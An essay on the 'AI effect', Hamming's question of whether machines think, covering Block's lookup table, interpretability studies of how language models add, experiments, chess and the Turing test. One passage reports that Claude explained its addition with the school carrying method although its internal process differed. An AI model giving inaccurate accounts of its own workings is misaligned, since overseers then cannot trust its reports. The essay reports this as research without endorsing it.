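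In Hamming's multiplication example, a child and an adult who learned the same school method would go through the same steps: nine one-digit products, then the additions. If the child is thinking and the adult is not, "how" the task is done cannot mean the steps. It might mean attention, or having to work out what to do next. But then people would think less as they became more skilled, which may be true of arithmetic but sounds wrong for chess. Hamming also relied only on how the three cases felt to him. His suggestion is not well-posed until someone says which differences in method count.

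The philosopher Ned Block had put the idea more precisely in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to everything that ever did or could happen to them, and yet one could be intelligent and the other not. But Block did not require a thinker to work as humans do. If we met Martians who behaved like us, traded with us and enjoyed our films, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds used quite different mechanisms.

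Block's main example is a machine that looks up every answer. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes it in detail. The machine stores every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types something, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. It would pass the Turing test, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

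The machine Block described could not exist in the universe as we know it. McDermott, a computer scientist, limited the judge to short messages made mostly of common words, and still counted about 3 × 10^367 possible messages at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 in the smallest units physicists use. For an hour's conversation, the number of entries in the table would be more than 17,000 digits long. This doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is, not what anyone could build. But it means his example doesn't support the common belief that a small set of tricks could pass the test.

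McDermott's reply to the argument itself concerns where the table comes from. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its answers in advance and storing them, and in principle an automatic procedure could do this to the whole model until only a table remained. The table would be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott argued that we should grant it the same mental states we would grant the original. He concluded that nobody can dismiss the table out of hand.

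Hamming's example clarifies what Block and McDermott disagree about. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries. A machine that consults it gives the right answer, but most of us would say that the multiplying happened when someone filled in the table. Block can likewise say that the thinking happened when someone filled in his machine's table. McDermott's argument works only if optimising a program preserves its mental states, and anyone who judges thinking by how it is done has reason to doubt that. McDermott does show that the simplicity of the lookup proves little, since the table might hold all the structure of a mind. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejected Block's argument for another reason. He agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but held that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

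### How language models add

Anyone could read Samuel's weights and Gelernter's rules. How a modern language model does arithmetic is much harder to work out, because the model is a neural net that learned to continue text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. They identified internal components that respond to recognisable things, mapped how these influence each other, and checked the map by suppressing some of them and observing how the output changed. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

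For 36 + 59 they found two parallel processes. One estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and here the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the model answers 95. In general, if the estimate is less than five away from the true sum, the last digit is enough to identify the sum.

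Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and found that they represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with ten places, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5. Larger circles and a straight line represent the size of the number.

Neither method is the one Hamming's child was learning, or Block's table. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, but a table of last digits needs only 100, and a child who knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15 has something like the smaller table too. Anyone who thinks a machine must add or multiply as people do in order to think will count these results against the models. Block's remarks about the Martians suggest that he would not consider a difference in method a good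 enough reason to do so.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. In their view, the model learned to describe addition from text people had written, and learned to do addition separately. Its account is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. Hamming had similar doubts about people's accounts of their own thinking. He wrote that experts could report only the conscious part of a diagnosis, and that chess players told psychologists only "what they think they think".

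## Defining intelligence as what machines cannot do

A Jesuit-trained engineer offered the definition "Thinking is what humans can do and machines cannot do". Hamming remarked that this apparently solved the problem once and for all, then asked his readers whether they liked the definition and thought it fair. He and his colleagues had told the engineer that better machines and programs might narrow any obvious difference between people and machines and, in the long run, might leave none.

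The effect of this definition depends on what "cannot" means. If it means "cannot at present", whether people are thinking depends on what engineers have built. A clerk adding up a column of figures would have been thinking in 1600 but not after Pascal built his calculator in the 1640s. If it means "could never", the definition stays fixed, but nobody can apply it without knowing everything machines could ever do. And if machines could one day do everything humans do, no human has ever thought. Either way, "machines cannot think" becomes true by definition, so no evidence can count against it.

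John Meszar (1953), who directed the development of telephone switching systems at Bell Laboratories, defended a similar rule in the company's magazine. Hamming did not name his engineer, and nothing connects that engineer to Meszar. Meszar listed mental tasks that circuits now did too, such as finding a free line in a group, working out the charge for a call, and multiplying 574968 by 759826. He concluded that much mental effort is not thinking, and suggested that any mental process that automatic systems can adequately reproduce is not thinking either. This rule required no positive definition of thinking, was easy to apply, and left room for future machines. He accepted that the area called "thinking" might shrink a great deal, and expected machines to forecast the weather and translate languages. He thought people would keep inventing, imagining and philosophising, because nobody can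 write rigorous rules for these.

Meszar's article challenges Hamming's fear that people who denied that machines could think would be slow to use them, because Meszar recommended his rule so that people would readily accept machines doing the work of the brain. But he conflated two ideas. One was that following rigid rules is not thinking, a claim that could be wrong and that would rule out long multiplication even if no machine had ever done it. The other was that whatever machines reproduce is not thinking, which is true by definition because any activity that engineers build a machine to do no longer counts as thinking.

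### The paradox

Hamming thought that most people who hold the engineer's view hide it "behind a facade of words". They ask for a reasonable test of learning, originality or intelligence, and when a program passes, they see that the test had a mechanical solution. He called the result a paradox. As an argument it goes like this:

1. Someone names a task that supposedly requires thought.
2. A programmer writes a program that does it.
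3. A program is a mechanical procedure, so the task has a mechanical solution.
4. Nothing that has a mechanical solution requires thought.
5. So the task did not require thought, and the program gets no credit for doing it.

The same steps work for any task, so under this definition no program can ever count as thinking. Hamming added that people react this way even when the program uses random numbers from the real world.

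The weak point is step 4, because it may apply to people too. Hamming described "hard AI" as the view that humans are machines, so suitable programs could do anything humans do. If that is right, everything people do has a mechanical solution, and by step 4 none of it requires thought. Anyone who wants to keep step 4 and still say that people think must suppose that people have something physics leaves out. Hamming asked how such a thing could affect the motion of the molecules in a brain and, if it could not, how it could affect the world at all.

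We can reject step 4 without accepting that every successful program thinks. People can do by rote what they once did thoughtfully, as Hamming found with his own multiplication. We can still ask how a particular program got its result, but we can't conclude that it doesn't think merely because it is a program.

### Pride, religion and vitalism

Hamming blamed the resistance partly on the injured ego he had described to his class. But he also thought we want to believe that machines can think, because they could then help us so much. Either motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

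His other explanation was religion. If God made man in his image and we then make machines in ours, we are in some sense God's equals, which Hamming called "a bit embarrassing". He thought that believing in an essential difference between humans and everything else forces people to adopt the engineer's definition. Religious belief doesn't seem to require it, though. Turing had replied to the theological objection in 1950 that building thinking machines no more usurps God's power to create souls than having children does. AI can also influence religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI lowered religious conviction.

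Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, suggested that most people think no machine can be creative because they believe creativity needs a gift that nobody can explain, while anything a machine does can be explained. He thought believing in such a gift might also comfort us, because our own shortcomings seem more excusable if our heroes have a magical gift.

Hamming compared this with vitalism in chemistry, the belief that living things contain something that lifeless matter lacks and cannot produce. Chemists had long believed that only living things could make organic compounds. Then Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a waste product of the body, in his laboratory. Hamming dated this to "around 1823", but Wöhler reported it in 1828. Hamming said that most chemists apparently still believed in vitalism as late as 1850, so he avoided the popular story that the synthesis ended it at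 once. The historian Douglas McKie called that story a legend in 1944, and Peter Ramberg argued in 2000 that later chemists had turned the synthesis into a founding myth for their subject. Wöhler's ingredients came from animal material, so his contemporaries could doubt whether he had started from lifeless matter.

The comparison shows how a series of particular successes can overcome a supposedly permanent barrier. Hamming rightly added that chemists do not and cannot have proof that they can make every compound the body makes. But chemists can test whether laboratory urea is the same substance as urea from a kidney, and there is no such test for thought. Meszar similarly compared a machine's mental work to quartz-like crystals grown in a factory, which are as genuine as mined ones. He accepted that the machine's product was real, but then stopped calling the work that produced it thinking.

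### Others who saw the pattern

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) identifies a closely related idea in a 1948 report by Turing. Turing said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One man might consider a machine intelligent, while another who had found out its rules would not. Minsky wrote in 1961 that he used "intelligence" for little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". The historian Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems.

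The best-known version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In *CV*, an online list of his work and sayings, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and gives it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording is about a research field, and might be true simply because successful techniques get their own names. Tesler's is about intelligence itself, and he was describing people who consider it uniquely human and deny it to animals as well as machines. Hamming published much later than most of these writers and recorded the engineer's remark nearly fifty years after hearing it, so his account cannot establish who noticed the pattern first.

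Turing and Minsky also offered a different explanation from Hamming's main one. They thought people withdraw credit because they now understand how the machine works, which need not involve pride. A conjuring trick also becomes less impressive once we know how it is done, and Minsky pointed out that a theorem seems trivial once we really understand its proof. If this were the whole explanation, people should be more willing to credit language models with intelligence, since even their makers only partly understand how they work. Yet *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) describes a dinner with the entrepreneur Aleks Jakulin, who was impressed by the new models but certain that they were not intelligent.

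### Experiments on the AI effect

Santoro and Monin tested a version of the effect in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023 as *The AI Effect*. Simmons (2023) describes the main studies in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. The psychologists listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a personality, a sense of humour or relationships. They checked the division with 200 people. Then about 800 others read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human.

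People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who had read about trees. In another of the studies, simply mentioning advances in AI had the same effect. The researchers had also predicted that readers would rate the shared traits as less essential, but they did not. Logic seemed as essential to being human as before, even though machines were now good at it.

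These results support only part of Hamming's account. They suggest that news about machines makes people attach more importance to what machines still lack. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so the people who read about AI probably didn't differ from the others beforehand. But Hamming's paradox also predicts that people attach less importance to an ability once a machine has it, and the unchanged ratings for logic and language are evidence against that. Santoro and Monin also asked about being human, not about thinking, and someone can consistently believe that machines think and that love matters more to being human. They collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wondered whether people who now use such systems every day would react the same way.

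In other experiments, people responded in the opposite way. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes research in which people who saw an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities came to see other people as less human. When the robot had superhuman abilities, the effect reversed. The proposed explanation is that people contrast themselves with a machine that is clearly different from them, but blur the distinction when it is similar. Hamming would have expected them to defend the distinction most firmly when a machine came close to erasing it.

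Many people readily credit machines with minds. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, announced in 1958 that there were already machines that think, learn and create. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and users confided in it as if it understood them. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and that those who used it more were more inclined to think so. Consciousness isn't the same as thinking, but familiarity had not made these users more dismissive.

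### When it is fair to change the test

People may be right to abandon a test once a machine has passed it. An optician's chart tests sight only in people who have not memorised it, so if someone can recite the letters with their eyes shut, we should use another chart. Most tests of human intelligence are similarly indirect. A person who plays chess well has usually had to learn, plan and concentrate, and probably has abilities that are useful elsewhere, but none of this need be true of a chess program. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes the complaint that people move the goalposts each time, but also the view that revised tests reflect a better understanding of intelligence. On the second view, building chess programs taught us that excellent chess doesn't require general intelligence.

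This objection to Hamming is strong, because honest revision and evasion can look the same from outside. In both cases people keep proposing tests and dropping them once a machine passes. The difference is in how they treat the evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives a program a 1 per cent chance of being able to think, and expects a thinking program to pass some test 90 per cent of the time and an unthinking one 1 per cent of the time. If the program passes, the sceptic's estimate should rise to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48 per cent. If the sceptic now says that unthinking programs would pass half the time, the estimate rises only to about 2 per cent. The sceptic may be right to change that figure, but needs a reason, such as finding that the program had stored the answers. A sceptic who decides that the test is easy for unthinking programs only because this program passed is already assuming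 that it does not think.

Hamming's question about what evidence would show you that you are wrong helps distinguish revising a test from evading its result. Honest critics of a test can usually name another result that would change their minds, and they will apply the same standard to people, as we do with the eye chart. People who say that no result could count have in effect adopted the engineer's definition. Someone without a theory of thinking may honestly be unsure what would show it, which is different from ruling out all evidence. Hamming put his question to both sides, so someone who is certain that machines think should be able to answer it too.

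### Chess and the question of method

Hamming recalled that people had once been sure chess required thinking. By the mid-1990s he thought a machine would eventually beat the world champion, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue could evaluate about 200 million positions a second, and many people dismissed its victory as brute force.

Some critics had never accepted chess as a test. According to Gonçalves, Turing was happy to use it until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi demanded mastery of language instead. Polanyi dismissed chess as bound by rules. So part of the apparent change of mind about chess may come from comparing what different people said at different times.

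Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports that after Deep Blue won, he asked "so what?", because the victory revealed nothing about how people play. He had long cared about explaining human thought, and Hamming had made the same complaint about chess programs before the match, so Hofstadter's response may not have been the evasion its timing suggests. He was also open to other evidence, and in 2023 he publicly reversed his view of neural nets, as the title of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* indicates.

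Hamming suggested that thinking may lie in how something is done, but this suggestion can easily become the kind of excuse he condemned. His own feeling about the multiplying computer was much like the reaction to programs that he criticised in his readers. Unless someone specifies which methods count as thinking, a sceptic can accept any result and still say the machine got it the wrong way.

Specifying a method makes the test fair and possible to pass. Suppose a sceptic in 1995 had asked for strong chess from a program that examined no more than 100 positions before a move, the most that Hamming's human players reported. The neural net that Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) would have passed. It scored each legal move, typically a few dozen, without looking further ahead, and reached grandmaster strength in fast online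 games against people.

The sceptic could reply that the vast computation had only moved into training, which used about 15 billion scores from a conventional chess program. People do not learn this way, but the objection adds a new condition, and the sceptic should now say how much training is allowed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* argues that the brain is itself the product of brute force, because evolution shaped it. A sceptic who objects to the computation used to train a neural net therefore has to explain why the same objection does not apply to human evolution.

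### The Turing test and mathematics

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, judges chose it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona the figure was 36 per cent, and for the program ELIZA it was 23 per cent. By the standard Hamming attributed to Turing, this result proved that GPT-4.5 with the persona could think.

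Gonçalves answers six common criticisms of the test, including that it rewards deception, makes a poor benchmark and teaches us nothing about AI. Several of these criticisms are much older than the machines that passed the test. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" in 1995, the year Minsky urged the sponsor of an annual chatbot contest to drop his "stupid prize". Hamming had also criticised the test in print by 1997. People who rejected the test then can reject the 2025 result without changing their standard, but those who accepted it until a machine passed need a better reason than the machine's success to reject it now.

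The persona gives a reason to doubt that the test measures thinking. Its short set of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, and it is hard to believe that they also turned an unthinking program into a thinking one. The test seems to measure how well a program passes for human, and a thinking program that didn't try to pass could fail. The same reason would apply to a person who behaved oddly. It does not show that GPT-4.5 cannot think, since the model had the same abilities with and without the persona. Gonçalves argues that passing the test taught us that a machine can master language from patterns of use, and asks who would have said beforehand that learning and using language require no intelligence.

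*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (March 2026) raises the same issue in mathematics. It warns against a "god of the gaps" view, which would define essential human achievement by an ever-shorter list of things that AI cannot yet do. The phrase comes from arguments that credit God with whatever science cannot yet explain, so that God's role shrinks as science advances. The paper also observes that we are used to people being unreliable or succeeding by luck, but judge AI far more harshly for the same faults.

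Some ways of discounting a machine's part in a proof are fairer than others. Finding a proof isn't routine just because a computer can check every step, since a computer can also check some proofs that people found. If a mathematician guided the machine, pointing to that guidance is more reasonable, because who contributed which ideas is a factual question that a record of their work could help to answer. A sceptic who makes this objection can also say what would be more convincing, such as a proof of comparable difficulty that an AI found without a mathematician's guidance.
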